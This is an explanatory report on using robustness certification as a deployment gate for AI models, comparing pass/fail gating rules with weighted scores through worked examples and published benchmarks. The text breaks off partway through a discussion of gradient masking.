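# Robustness certification as a gate for deploying AI models: making a pass on one metric a condition for the next

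## What robustness certification and a deployment gate are

Robustness certification means checking, and then vouching for, an AI model's ability to keep working when its inputs are disturbed or attacked. A deployment gate is a test that a model must pass before its developer may release it, however good its other results are. When robustness certification serves as the gate, no model may be deployed until it has passed the robustness test. Under a stricter version of the rule, none of its other results count until then either.

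A system that reads road signs from a car's camera, for example, contains a classifier, a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 50". Its developers gave a training procedure many thousands of labelled photographs, and the procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers until most of its answers were right, without anyone writing down what a stop sign looks like. Such a model can do very well on clear photographs, but it also has to read signs in fog and signs with stickers on them.

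### Robustness and how to measure it

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. Under this definition, a model is robust only relative to a specified level of performance and a specified kind of change.

A perturbation is a defined change to an input. Fog, sensor noise, blur and mud on the lens are natural perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is one an attacker chooses to produce a wrong answer, such as a few stickers placed exactly where they make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Because an attacker targets the model's weak points, a model that performs well in fog can still fail when a few stickers are added. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence from one type of change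 does not establish robustness under every other type.

Two percentages do most of the work in what follows. Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right both undisturbed and under every perturbation considered. For a classifier f, test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a set P of perturbations:

- clean accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n
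- robust accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(p(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every p in P) / n

Suppose the classifier reads 970 of 1,000 photographs of signs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 97%. The tester then makes a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each photograph, and the classifier reads 920, 930 and 910 of these correctly, an average of 92%. The failures fall partly on different signs, so the classifier reads only 860 photographs correctly in all four versions, and its robust accuracy is 86%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it is usually below the average over the perturbations, because a single misread version is enough to count the photograph as a failure.

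Each of these percentages is a metric, a quantity that describes how a model performs. A metric becomes a test only when somebody sets a threshold that it must reach. The same 86% passes at a threshold of 85% and fails at 90%. In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that detects malicious software, measured by recall, the share of malicious samples that it catches. They set the threshold at 0.95 for samples that an attacker had altered to escape notice, and the detector's recall on those samples was 0. A gate adds a consequence to the test by stopping a model that misses the threshold from going on to the next step.

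### What a robustness claim has to name

No test could refute the claim "Our sign classifier is robust to bad weather", because its maker can always reply that the fog was too thick or that 80% accuracy is good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues list what a claim must specify before anyone can weigh the evidence for it: the system being assessed, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the tester adds random noise of a stated severity to the images.

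In that form, the claim about the sign classifier might read:

> Version 3.2 of the sign classifier (the system) names the correct sign (the acceptable behaviour) in daylight photographs, both as taken and with medium-severity fog, rain or snow added by a fixed simulation program (the conditions). It is correct on all four versions of at least 85% of the photographs in the test set (the acceptance criterion).

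This claim can now be disproved if it is false. It is also usefully narrower than the original sentence, since it does not cover night driving, heavy snow, version 3.3 or the car as a whole. The camera, its housing and the software that passes images to the classifier can all fail while the classifier works as claimed, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness failures can come from interactions among components as well as from the model. A developer who wants to make a claim about the whole sign-reading system has to name the whole system and test it. The operational domain is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which a certificate holds.

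### Two meanings of "certified"

Researchers in machine learning and people who approve products both speak of certification, and they mean different things by it.

Researchers usually use "robustness certification" to mean a mathematical guarantee about a model's answers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a function that checks whether a small perturbation could change a network's classification of a given input. An answer that passes the check counts as "certified robust". For a network f, an input x and a size ε, the guarantee is that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. This covers far more altered inputs than a tester could try one at a time. Other methods give a statistical guarantee, which holds with a stated probability. This report calls either kind a robustness certificate.

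The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "stop" to every image would receive a perfect certificate for every image and every ε. Robust accuracy therefore counts only the answers that are also correct.

Road signs are a standard test case for robustness certification. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the report of a contest between programs that prove or refute robustness guarantees, includes networks trained on a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. The programs had to determine whether a network's answer could change if no pixel value moved by more than 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark. In several cases the programs found a perturbation that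 changed the answer, while other cases remained undecided.

These certificates have limits that matter for a gate. According to *When to Trust AI* (2023), the vast majority of evaluation methods dealt with small, bounded changes to the input numbers and scaled only to low-dimensional models. Changes in lighting or the movement of an object, which would matter more to a driver, remained a research problem. The 2024 competition deliberately included a network with 138 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to push the size up. The certifier is also software, so it can have flaws of its own. Tobler and colleagues showed that earlier certifiers were unsound in certain circumstances, which an attacker could exploit, and they wrote a replacement whose code they proved correct.

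People who approve products use "certification" to mean an act by an institution. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, give the standard definition, which is written confirmation by an outside party that a product, process or service meets requirements set out beforehand. Anisetti and colleagues break the procedure into a property (such as confidentiality), a target that should have the property, and a way of collecting evidence. An authority defines all three, and an accredited laboratory collects the evidence on its behalf. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use the word more broadly, in a sense that does not always involve an outside authority, in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a group of mostly French aerospace, rail and car companies and research institutes. In this report, a certification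 scheme is the set of rules by which a body tests a product and declares that it meets stated requirements.

A sign classifier can have either kind of certification without the other. Suppose a doctoral student trains one and proves that, for 800 of 1,000 test photographs, no pixel change of size 5 or less can alter the answer. The student has 800 robustness certificates but no approval. No authority has decided that size 5 or 800 photographs is enough, or that pixel changes are the right thing to worry about in a car.

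Suppose that a carmaker submits a sign reader to an approval authority, which drives it past a few hundred signs, finds that it meets the requirements and certifies it. Nobody has proved anything about its answers on images from outside the test drive. The closest real counterpart is intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and helps the driver keep to it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lays down test procedures and technical requirements for approving these systems, either as part of a vehicle or as separate units. The approval applies to a type of system, which the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, defines as a combination of specific hardware and overall software architecture that does not differ in essential respects, such as how well it determines the speed limit.

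The two meanings can be combined when an institution uses the guarantee as evidence for its decision. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that a statistical test then check whether the model's failure probability over those inputs is within the limit.

### Where test-based certification came from

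Anisetti and colleagues date the test-based certification of software to the 1980s and the Orange Book, the nickname of a US Department of Defense (1985) standard for evaluating the security of computer systems. The standard had four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top, with classes inside them. Each class kept the requirements of the one below it and added new ones, which were printed in capitals. Systems that were evaluated but did not meet the requirements for any higher class were placed in D. In the lower classes, assurance came mostly from testing the parts of the system that mattered for security, while in the higher classes it came increasingly from analysis of the design. The top class, A1, required the same features as B3, the class below it, but added formal specification and verification of the design.

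The Department of Defense also separated a product's rating from approval to use it in a particular setting, a distinction that is easy to miss in discussions of AI. Officials still had to judge the whole system in the place where it would run. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticized the scheme for giving manufacturers no reward for security beyond the literal requirements, and described it as an interim stage.

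Aviation contributed the numerical target. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s. That authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of one per ten million flight hours for accidents caused by those systems. It assumed that at most a hundred distinct system failures could cause a catastrophe and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each failure a limit of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The US regulator adopted the approach in 1982. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy its rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

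Nobody can demonstrate such a figure by running the software and waiting for it to fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with ten copies tested at once, the first failure would be expected after 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, says that random testing can practically demonstrate failure rates only down to about 10⁻⁴. Aviation software standards therefore mainly cover how engineers specify, write and check the program. DO-178B, the version Rushby describes, sets 28 objectives for software at level D, the second lowest of its five levels, and 66 at level A, where an error could bring down the aircraft. Rushby finds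 it unclear how meeting more objectives translates into a lower failure rate.

These inherited practices fit learned models badly. Tambon and colleagues explain that in ordinary software, people write the rules as code, which an assessor can compare with the specification. In machine learning, the rules come from the training data, so the specification would have to cover the data and the learning process too. Delseny and colleagues add that learning is fundamentally probabilistic, while conventional programs are essentially deterministic. Some of the old checks also lose their meaning. At level A, DO-178B requires tests that exercise every condition that feeds into a decision in the code. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition and contains few such decisions, so a handful of photographs could run nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the network recognizes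 signs. Anisetti and colleagues also argue that "robustness" for a learned model has no usable definition until somebody states how the tester will produce the attacks.

What survives is the test itself, with its conditions and its threshold, and a decision that hangs on the result.

### Four tests for a sign classifier

Suppose the maker of the sign classifier chooses four tests before release. The thresholds and results below are invented, and another maker could justify different thresholds.

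| Test | Metric and conditions | Threshold | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of undisturbed photographs read correctly | at least 95% | 97% |
| Bad weather | Robust accuracy under simulated fog, rain and snow of medium severity | at least 85% | 86% |
| Deliberate tampering | Robust accuracy when an attacker may cover up to 5% of the sign with stickers | at least 70% | 41% |
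| Response time | Share of photographs answered within 50 milliseconds | at least 99% | 99.8% |

The candidate passes three tests and fails one. If the maker treats the four results separately, somebody has to decide whether a fast, accurate classifier that stickers can fool is good enough to sell. A colleague might argue that three passes out of four is a decent record, or that few people tamper with signs.

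The maker could instead put the tests in the order of the table and count each one only if the model has passed all those before it. The candidate would then stop at the tampering test, and its excellent response time would not count. A rival model that misread signs in the rain would stop one test earlier, even if it always read signs with stickers on them correctly. The measurements on both models would be the same as before, and only the rule for using them would change.

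## Rules that make one pass a condition for the next

The four tests for the sign classifier stand in a single line, but prerequisites can also branch. A directed graph makes the arrangement visible. Each test is a point, and an arrow from test A to test B means that a model must pass A before B. The maker's order looks like this:

> clean accuracy → bad weather → tampering → response time

Another maker might see no reason to make the response-time test depend on the weather and sticker tests, and replace the last arrow with one from clean accuracy directly to response time. A model that failed in the rain could then still pass the response-time test.

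Prerequisites must not form a loop. If the tampering test required a pass on response time, and the response-time test required a pass on tampering, neither could begin. Without loops, a workable order always exists. The designer can find one by starting at any test and moving to one of its prerequisites, then to a prerequisite of that one, and so on. Because there are finitely many tests and none can repeat, this process must end at a test with no prerequisites. The designer puts that test first, removes it from the list, and repeats the process with the rest. If two tests depend on each other, the designer can merge them into one test with two thresholds.

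A rule can decide whether the next test runs at all or only whether its result counts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures how consistently language models answer, uses the second kind. It applies its "prerequisite gates" in a fixed order. One requires the model to have answered the original multiple-choice question correctly, and another requires "None of the above" to be a sensible option to add to that question. When a question fails a gate, the program still runs at least part of the test and logs the output, but leaves the question out of the published rates. Unlike a deployment gate, which screens models, these gates screen test questions.

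A gate can also apply to only some verdicts. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) tests whether a model merely contains a piece of information or also uses it. Every verdict requires evidence coverage above 0.80, but only verdicts based on interventions also require a realism pass rate above 0.60 and a pass rate above 0.50 for effects linked to the item under test. An evaluation that fails the realism gate can therefore still support a weaker conclusion.

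### Four rules

Let m be a metric and τ (tau) its threshold. The gate g turns the metric into a yes or a no:

- g = 1 if m ≥ τ
- g = 0 if m < τ

For a metric where lower is better, such as delay in milliseconds, the inequalities are reversed. With K tests, the product g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K equals 1 only if the model passes every test, because a single zero makes the product zero.

Under the first rule, the tester stops at the first failure. Test k runs only if g₁ × … × g₍ₖ₋₁₎ = 1, and the model passes overall if it passes the last test. This saves the work of running the remaining tests after a failure, but nobody learns how the model would have done on them.

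The tester can instead run every test and require all the gates:

> accept if g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K = 1

The final verdict is the same as under the first rule, regardless of the order of the tests. Only the cost of testing and how much the developer learns differ.

The third rule gates first and then scores the survivors. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, writes it down for packages of documents that AI agents produce. With q for a quality score and θ (theta) for its pass mark:

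> accept if every g equals 1 and q ≥ θ

The fourth rule keeps a total score S but caps it when the model fails a required test. Each required test has its own cap, and c is the lowest cap among the tests that the model has failed, or 100 if it has failed none:

> final score = min(S, c)

If the score decides release, the final score must also reach a pass mark.

### The same results under each rule

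We now compare the candidate and the rival that misreads signs in the rain with a third invented model, which passes every test by a small margin. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Threshold | Candidate | Rival | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95 | 97 | 96 | 95.4 |
| Bad weather | 85 | 86 | 78 | 85.6 |
| Tampering | 70 | 41 | 96 | 71 |
| Response time | 99 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
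| Average, equal weights | none | 80.95 | 92.4 | 87.8 |

Suppose the pass mark for the average is 80. Under gate-then-score, the same average is the quality score, with a pass mark of 90. Under the cap rule, the pass mark is again 80, but failing the tampering test caps the total at 60, and failing the weather test caps it at 85.

| Rule | Candidate | Rival | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Accept (80.95) | Accept (92.4) | Accept (87.8) |
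| Stop at first failure | Refuse at tampering; response time never measured | Refuse at bad weather; two tests never run | Accept |
| Run all, require all | Refuse; one failure | Refuse; one failure | Accept |
| Gate, then score | Refuse; no score | Refuse; no score | Refuse (87.8) |
| Cap | Refuse (60) | Accept (85) | Accept (87.8) |

Under the weighted average, all three models pass, and the highest score goes to the rival, which misreads 22% of signs in at least one kind of weather. Both rules that use only gates reject it, but only running every test would show its maker that performance in bad weather is the only thing to fix.

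The all-rounder fails under gate-then-score because the quality mark is higher than the minimum average needed to pass all four gates. That minimum is 87.25, so a quality mark of 80 would never reject a model that had passed them. The rival passes under the cap rule because the cap of 85 is above the pass mark. A cap works as a gate only when it is below the pass mark, since a higher cap can lower a model's score but can't make it fail.

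The weighted average is compensatory, so a good result on one metric can make up for a bad one on another. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, calls a system non-compensatory if no number of satisfied conditions can make up for failing a required one. The same choice arises when judging people. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, gives the example of an employee who lets an AI tool write to files during a read-only task. Under a non-compensatory rule, a high knowledge score would not make up for that.

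None of the studies covered in the same review compared gates with weighted totals for placing people in jobs. According to the review, before anyone uses gates for consequential decisions, researchers should justify the thresholds, show that scoring is consistent, examine the false passes and false refusals, and find out whether the gates improve on a simpler method.

### When a weighted score lets a failed model through

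The candidate passed the weighted-average test with a sticker result of 41%. Such cases are possible with any weights unless the pass mark is high enough, and the proof also gives the minimum mark that rules them out.

Each metric x is a number between 0 and 1 and has a positive weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is S = w₁x₁ + … + w_K x_K, and a model passes if S ≥ θ. Test k is required and has a threshold τₖ > 0.

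Take a model that scores a perfect 1 on everything else and misses test k by a small amount δ (delta), so that xₖ = τₖ − δ. Its score is

> S = 1 − wₖ(1 − τₖ + δ)

As δ shrinks towards zero, S climbs towards 1 − wₖ(1 − τₖ) without reaching it. If the pass mark is anywhere below that value, some small enough δ gives a model that fails test k and still passes overall. If the pass mark is at that value or above, no such model exists, because nothing can score more than 1 on the other tests. A weighted score therefore blocks every failure on test k exactly when

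> θ ≥ 1 − wₖ(1 − τₖ)

To block every model that fails the sticker test, which has a weight of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.70, the mark must be at least 0.925. The other three tests need higher marks, up to 0.9975 for response time. A mark of 0.9975 would block every model that fails any of the four tests, but also the all-rounder and nearly every other model. To admit every model that passes all four tests, the mark must be 0.8725 or lower, so no single mark can both admit all of these models and block all the others.

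Changing the weights corrects one result but makes others wrong. With a weight of 0.7 on tampering and 0.1 on each of the other three, a pass mark of 0.79 is high enough to block every model that fails the sticker test. The candidate scores 0.570 and fails, as it should. But the rival passes with 0.946 despite failing the rain test, and the all-rounder fails with 0.777 although it meets all four thresholds.

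A weighted sum can give the same verdicts as requiring a model to pass every gate if it adds up the pass/fail results instead of the raw metrics. With weights that sum to 1, a model that passes every gate scores exactly 1, and any failure lowers the score by at least the smallest weight. The verdicts therefore match for any pass mark above 1 minus the smallest weight and no higher than 1. With four equal weights, the mark must be above 0.75 and no higher than 1.

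Lavi uses a case study of an AI system that suspends user accounts to prove that a score and a set of required conditions can lead to different decisions. Automated flags, a match with known abuse and high model confidence can raise the score above the threshold even when the system lacks enough context to justify a suspension. The proof assumes that the signals other than context can reach the threshold alone. Lavi then concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee the required conditions unless the score becomes an explicit set of hard constraints. This conclusion is too strong, because a high enough threshold on the raw score would also guarantee them, though it would cause many false refusals.

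### A benchmark that left no model eligible

*Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied required gates to six small image models that classify a driver's eyes as open or closed. Driver-monitoring systems use these classifications to estimate blinking and long eye closures.

Florez-Zela first measured the models without any gate. The clean test used 9,377 near-infrared images of five people who were not in the training data. The transfer test ran the models, without retraining, on 107,350 video frames of 14 people from RT-BENE, a dataset recorded in natural settings. The metric was macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each class, it combines the share of cases the model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct. It then averages the two classes, so the rare blinks count as much as the common open eyes.

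Three gates followed. Before timing anything, Florez-Zela checked parity, meaning that the models still gave the same answers after conversion for a Jetson Nano, a small computer built into devices. Each of the 12 converted versions, two per model, had to match the original's outputs on 16 images. The predicted class could not change on any image, and the 99th percentile of the differences in probability could not exceed 0.0001. All 12 passed. This check is a strict prerequisite, since a fast time is worthless if the converted model no longer gives the original's answers.

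The latency gate required a 95th-percentile processing time of at most 33.333 milliseconds per pair of eyes, which allows 30 pairs a second.

The safety gate was a robustness test, for which Florez-Zela retrained the models on RT-BENE and tested them on people left out of the training. The test applied 21 disturbances to the frames: 15 samples of random noise across three strengths, three changes of brightness and three degrees of motion blur. Under each disturbance, a model had to recognize at least half of the open-eye frames and at least half of the blinks. It also could not "collapse", which meant giving the same answer for at least 95% of the frames.

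| Model | Clean macro-F1 | Transfer macro-F1 | Latency (ms) | Lowest share of a class recognized | Collapses | Gates failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.9794 | 0.6034 | 23.6 | 18% | 0 | Safety |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.9566 | 0.2066 | 12.7 | 0% | 10 | Safety |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.9625 | 0.5551 | 46.9 | 16% | 0 | Latency, safety |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.9780 | 0.6314 | 50.9 | 0.6% | 5 | Latency, safety |
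| DeiT-Tiny | 0.9752 | 0.7771 | 52.7 | 31% | 0 | Latency, safety |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.9631 | 0.6387 | 64.1 | 0% | 15 | Latency, safety |

A model was eligible only if it passed the parity, latency and safety gates, so that their product was 1, and no model did. Florez-Zela had planned to compare the trade-offs of eligible models, but did not relax a threshold to make that comparison possible. The clean scores were all within 0.023 of one another, so they were little help in predicting this result. Every model's recognition was lowest under simulated noise. In one severe-noise sample, ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye as a blink.

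ShuffleNetV2 is also a real example of a weighted score favouring a model with a disqualifying failure. An older version of the benchmark combined accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness into one score for four of the six models. ShuffleNetV2 came first under all three sets of weights, including the one named "Safety", where it scored 0.8604 against 0.7920 for the runner-up. Florez-Zela then tried 176,851 combinations of weights, and ShuffleNetV2 won in about 75% of them. Every possible ranking of the four models appeared under at least one combination.

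The ranking of the six models could easily change, because the data come from few people and one training run per model. The finding that no model was eligible is harder to attribute to these limits, since even the best of the six fell to 31%, while a coin toss would recognize about half of each class. Florez-Zela presents the safety gate as a way to compare models, not as a standard for approving them for cars, and a model that passed it would still be far from approval.

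### Reporting every gate after a failure

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets three gates for steering, a way of changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A steering method adds a fixed list of numbers, v, multiplied by α (alpha), to the model's internal activity h at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The value of α sets the strength of the steering.

Steering can look better than it is if the tester adjusts α for each new situation. Ding and colleagues therefore use separate calibration data to choose one value for each model and method, which they call the fixed operating point, and keep it for all the tests. A company would also use a fixed value, since nobody retunes a deployed model for each user's prompt.

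The benchmark uses multiple-choice tests and covers six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, four steering methods and eight behaviours, such as refusing requests. The full gate results cover only eight combinations, from four models and two methods on the refusal task. The two methods are contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences in internal activity between paired examples, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which trains a simple classifier to find the direction that separates them.

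| Gate | Requirement | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Probability of the target answer at least 0.70 and up by at least 0.15; accuracy up by at least 0.05; variance at most 0.020 | 8 of 8 |
| 2. Utility | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks down by at most 0.02 | 4 of 8 |
| 3. Robustness | At least 80% of the target answer's probability retained under the worst disturbance | 7 of 8 |

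The third gate uses six disturbances, including a role for the model to play, a translation into Chinese and a question in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The worst of the six results decides whether a model passes. Llama-2-13B-Chat with ITI failed because it retained only 65.3% under Base64, although it retained 97.6% on average.

Ding and colleagues run all three gates on all eight combinations of model and method, and publish the results, even when a combination fails the first gate. If they had stopped at the first failure, all eight would have ended at gate 1, the control gate, and looked equally bad. The full results show that the two methods have different faults. ITI failed the utility gate on all four models, while CAA passed it on all four. Gemma-7B with CAA passed both utility and robustness, and missed only one of the control gate's four requirements,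 with a target-answer probability of 0.58 instead of the required 0.70.

A pass that follows an earlier failure needs careful interpretation. The robustness gate measures the share of control that survives a disturbance, and Gemma-7B with CAA had little control to begin with. Its probability of the target answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, which counts as 83% retained and is enough to pass. However, 0.48 is about what guessing would give on two-option questions. The result is worth publishing as a diagnosis, but it does not show that the steering works under disturbance.

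### Gating first and scoring afterwards

Buyers choosing one product from several need a ranking as well as a list of requirements. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a gate-then-score protocol for this. The protocol grew out of a trial at a global bank, where a panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms for building AI agents and rated each from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities.

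The proposed gates include correct authorization, complete audit records, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a minimum level of reliability. Only platforms that pass every gate receive a weighted score, and the buyer picks the highest-scoring platform within set limits on cost and delay. The protocol runs the reliability and attack tests on every platform before it applies the gates, so the gates do not reduce the amount of testing.

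The bank's trial used only the scores, so the gates remain untested. The ratings show why a total may need gates. Eight of the nine capabilities had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, which Ali and colleagues attribute to a halo effect in which a polished demonstration raised the marks for everything. Changing the weights can do little when the scores all move together. A separate test of whether the agent respects its permissions would add information that the total lacks.

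In some benchmarks, models differ more in how often they pass the gate than in how well they score once they have passed. *KWBench* (2026) gives language models professional tasks and checks whether they recognize the underlying problem without a hint. To pass a task, a model must meet its mandatory criteria, and for 74% of the tasks at least one of these checks that the model has avoided a particular disastrous answer. On the tasks they passed, the eight best models all had quality scores between 76.6% and 84.1%. Each model passed a different set of tasks, but scores were also close on the 26 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed, where they averaged 0.816 and 0.819.

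Gates catch only the failures they were written to check for. Liu describes an automated research pipeline whose output passed every check in July 2026, even though the final report gave a score of 100 and a "Gold" result when the underlying evidence supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate. Each file was valid on its own, but the files contradicted each other. Liu's remedy is to add required checks that the files agree and a separate program that recalculates the decision from the evidence. It is not yet known whether this works better than existing checks.

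### Caps in practice

A cap suits an assessor who wants a failure to limit the score without ending the assessment. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (Bottarelli, Epiphaniou and colleagues, 2025) uses caps in a framework for the systems that governments and companies use to identify people online. The framework groups more than 400 metrics into over 65 mechanisms, such as access control, and groups the mechanisms into six pillars: security, privacy, ethics, resilience, robustness and reliability. A mechanism's score is the weighted sum of its metrics, and a pillar's score is the weighted sum of its mechanisms.

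Bottarelli and colleagues noticed that a system could miss something critical and still do well on these sums. They therefore let the framework mark some metrics as mandatory and give each of these two caps. Automated password recovery, for example, has caps of 40% and 80%. A system without it can score at most 40% for the mechanism concerned and at most 80% for the resilience pillar:

- mechanism score = min(weighted sum of its metrics, lowest mechanism cap among the mandatory metrics missed)
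- pillar score = min(weighted sum of its mechanisms, lowest pillar cap among the mandatory metrics missed)

Suppose the mechanism has ten equally weighted metrics and the system meets all of them except password recovery. The weighted sum is 90%, and the cap lowers it to 40%. If the pillar has five equally weighted mechanisms and the other four are perfect, its sum is 98% and its final score is 80%. The missed metric therefore lowers the pillar's score less than the mechanism's, which would not be possible with a plain gate. The assessment software would normally show a score of 80% in green, but a missed mandatory metric turns the pillar deep pink, so the failure stays visible.

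Bottarelli and colleagues also had to add an exception because of the caps. If a system will never include a particular mechanism, that mechanism's mandatory metrics would permanently limit the pillar's score, so assessors may exclude the mechanism altogether. The exception is reasonable, but an assessor could also use it to avoid a cap by excluding a mechanism that fails. Readers therefore need to see the list of exclusions alongside any capped score.

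A cap can also vary with the result instead of switching on at a threshold. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make long videos, multiplies completeness C by a factor that combines quality Q and process P, all between 0 and 1. Apart from a small floor that keeps C and P from counting as zero, the total is

> S = 100 × C × Q^(3/4) × P^(1/4)

The last two terms can never exceed 1, so the total can never exceed 100 × C. A video with 0.5 for completeness and 0.9 for each of the other two measures scores 45, whereas a plain average of the three would give about 77. Even with perfect quality and process, its score could not exceed 50.

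## Why one metric may depend on another

The maker of the sign classifier made bad-weather accuracy depend on clean accuracy, and response time depend on resistance to tampering, for different reasons. Robust accuracy in bad weather counts only photographs that the model also reads correctly when undisturbed, so by definition it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Resistance to tampering does not limit response time in this way. The maker put it first because it considers a classifier that stickers can fool unacceptable, however fast it is.

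A prerequisite can therefore be based on definition or priority. It can also be based on validity, when nobody can interpret the later result unless an earlier check has succeeded. The reason for the prerequisite determines whether, after a failure, the tester may withhold the next test, its result or only the approval.

### Definition

The sign classifier read 970 of 1,000 undisturbed photographs correctly, and 860 in all four versions. The 30 photographs it misread undisturbed already count against its robust accuracy, so the tester can skip their other three versions. Skipping them doesn't change the robust accuracy as long as the tester still divides by 1,000, which gives 86%. Dividing by 970 gives 88.7%, which is the share of correctly read undisturbed photographs that the classifier also read correctly in fog, rain and snow.

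A much weaker classifier can do better on that question:

| | Sign classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when undisturbed | 970 | 600 |
| Correct in all four versions | 860 | 582 |
| Robust accuracy (share of all 1,000) | 86% | 58.2% |
| Survival rate (share of those correct when undisturbed) | 88.7% | 97% |

The weak classifier may have read only the large, well-lit signs correctly in clear conditions, and those are also the easiest to read in fog. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the survival rate, so a high survival rate means little without the clean accuracy.

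Researchers already use measures of this type. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) scores robustness to attack as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, to separate robustness from general performance. That is a sensible aim for research, but a gate built on the ratio needs a separate threshold for clean accuracy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer, relative to the size of the image. Like a robustness certificate, this definition ignores whether the answer is correct.

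The definitions of the metrics justify less than the maker's arrow suggests. The weather test requires 85% accuracy, so a model with a clean accuracy of 80% cannot pass it, and the tester can record the failure without making any foggy images. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% fails the clean test, which requires 95%, but it could still reach 85% in bad weather. The tester would need a reason other than the definitions to stop there.

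### Validity and gradient masking

A model can do well in a robustness test because it is robust or because the attack was weak. Many attacks use the model's gradient, which shows the small pixel changes that increase the model's error fastest. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient no longer leads an attack to the images that fool the model. Those images still exist, and an attacker with a better method can find them.

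Gomes measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the models. A one-step attack follows the gradient once, while a many-step attack recalculates it between steps. AutoAttack is a standard set of four strong attacks. Attack sizes are the largest permitted change to a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Undisturbed | One-step, size 16 | Many-step, size 8 | AutoAttack, size 8 | Direction agreement |
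|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Trained on one-step attacks of size 16 | 71.0 | 88.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Trained on many-step attacks of size 8 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 |

The second model was more accurate under the one-step attack than on unaltered photographs, but a many-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have passed it. Adversarial Interpolation's weakness was harder to detect, because it also did well against the many-step attack and lost nearly half of that accuracy only under AutoAttack.

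Developers can cause masking unintentionally. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports it in some runs of TRADES, a well-established method for training robust models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, the limited precision of computer arithmetic gave the attacks gradients of zero, which made the classifiers look more robust than they were.

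Researchers look for several signs of gradient masking. An attack without access to the gradient may succeed more often than one with it. Accuracy may stay the same when the attacker can make larger changes, or stay above zero when there is no limit on the changes. A simple check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them and got comparable results, which suggests that masking explained the defence's apparent robustness.

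Gomes considered such checklists crude, because they mostly give a yes or a no, and proposed five metrics for the degree of masking:

- the size of the gradient
- the error made by treating the model's output as a straight-line function near the image
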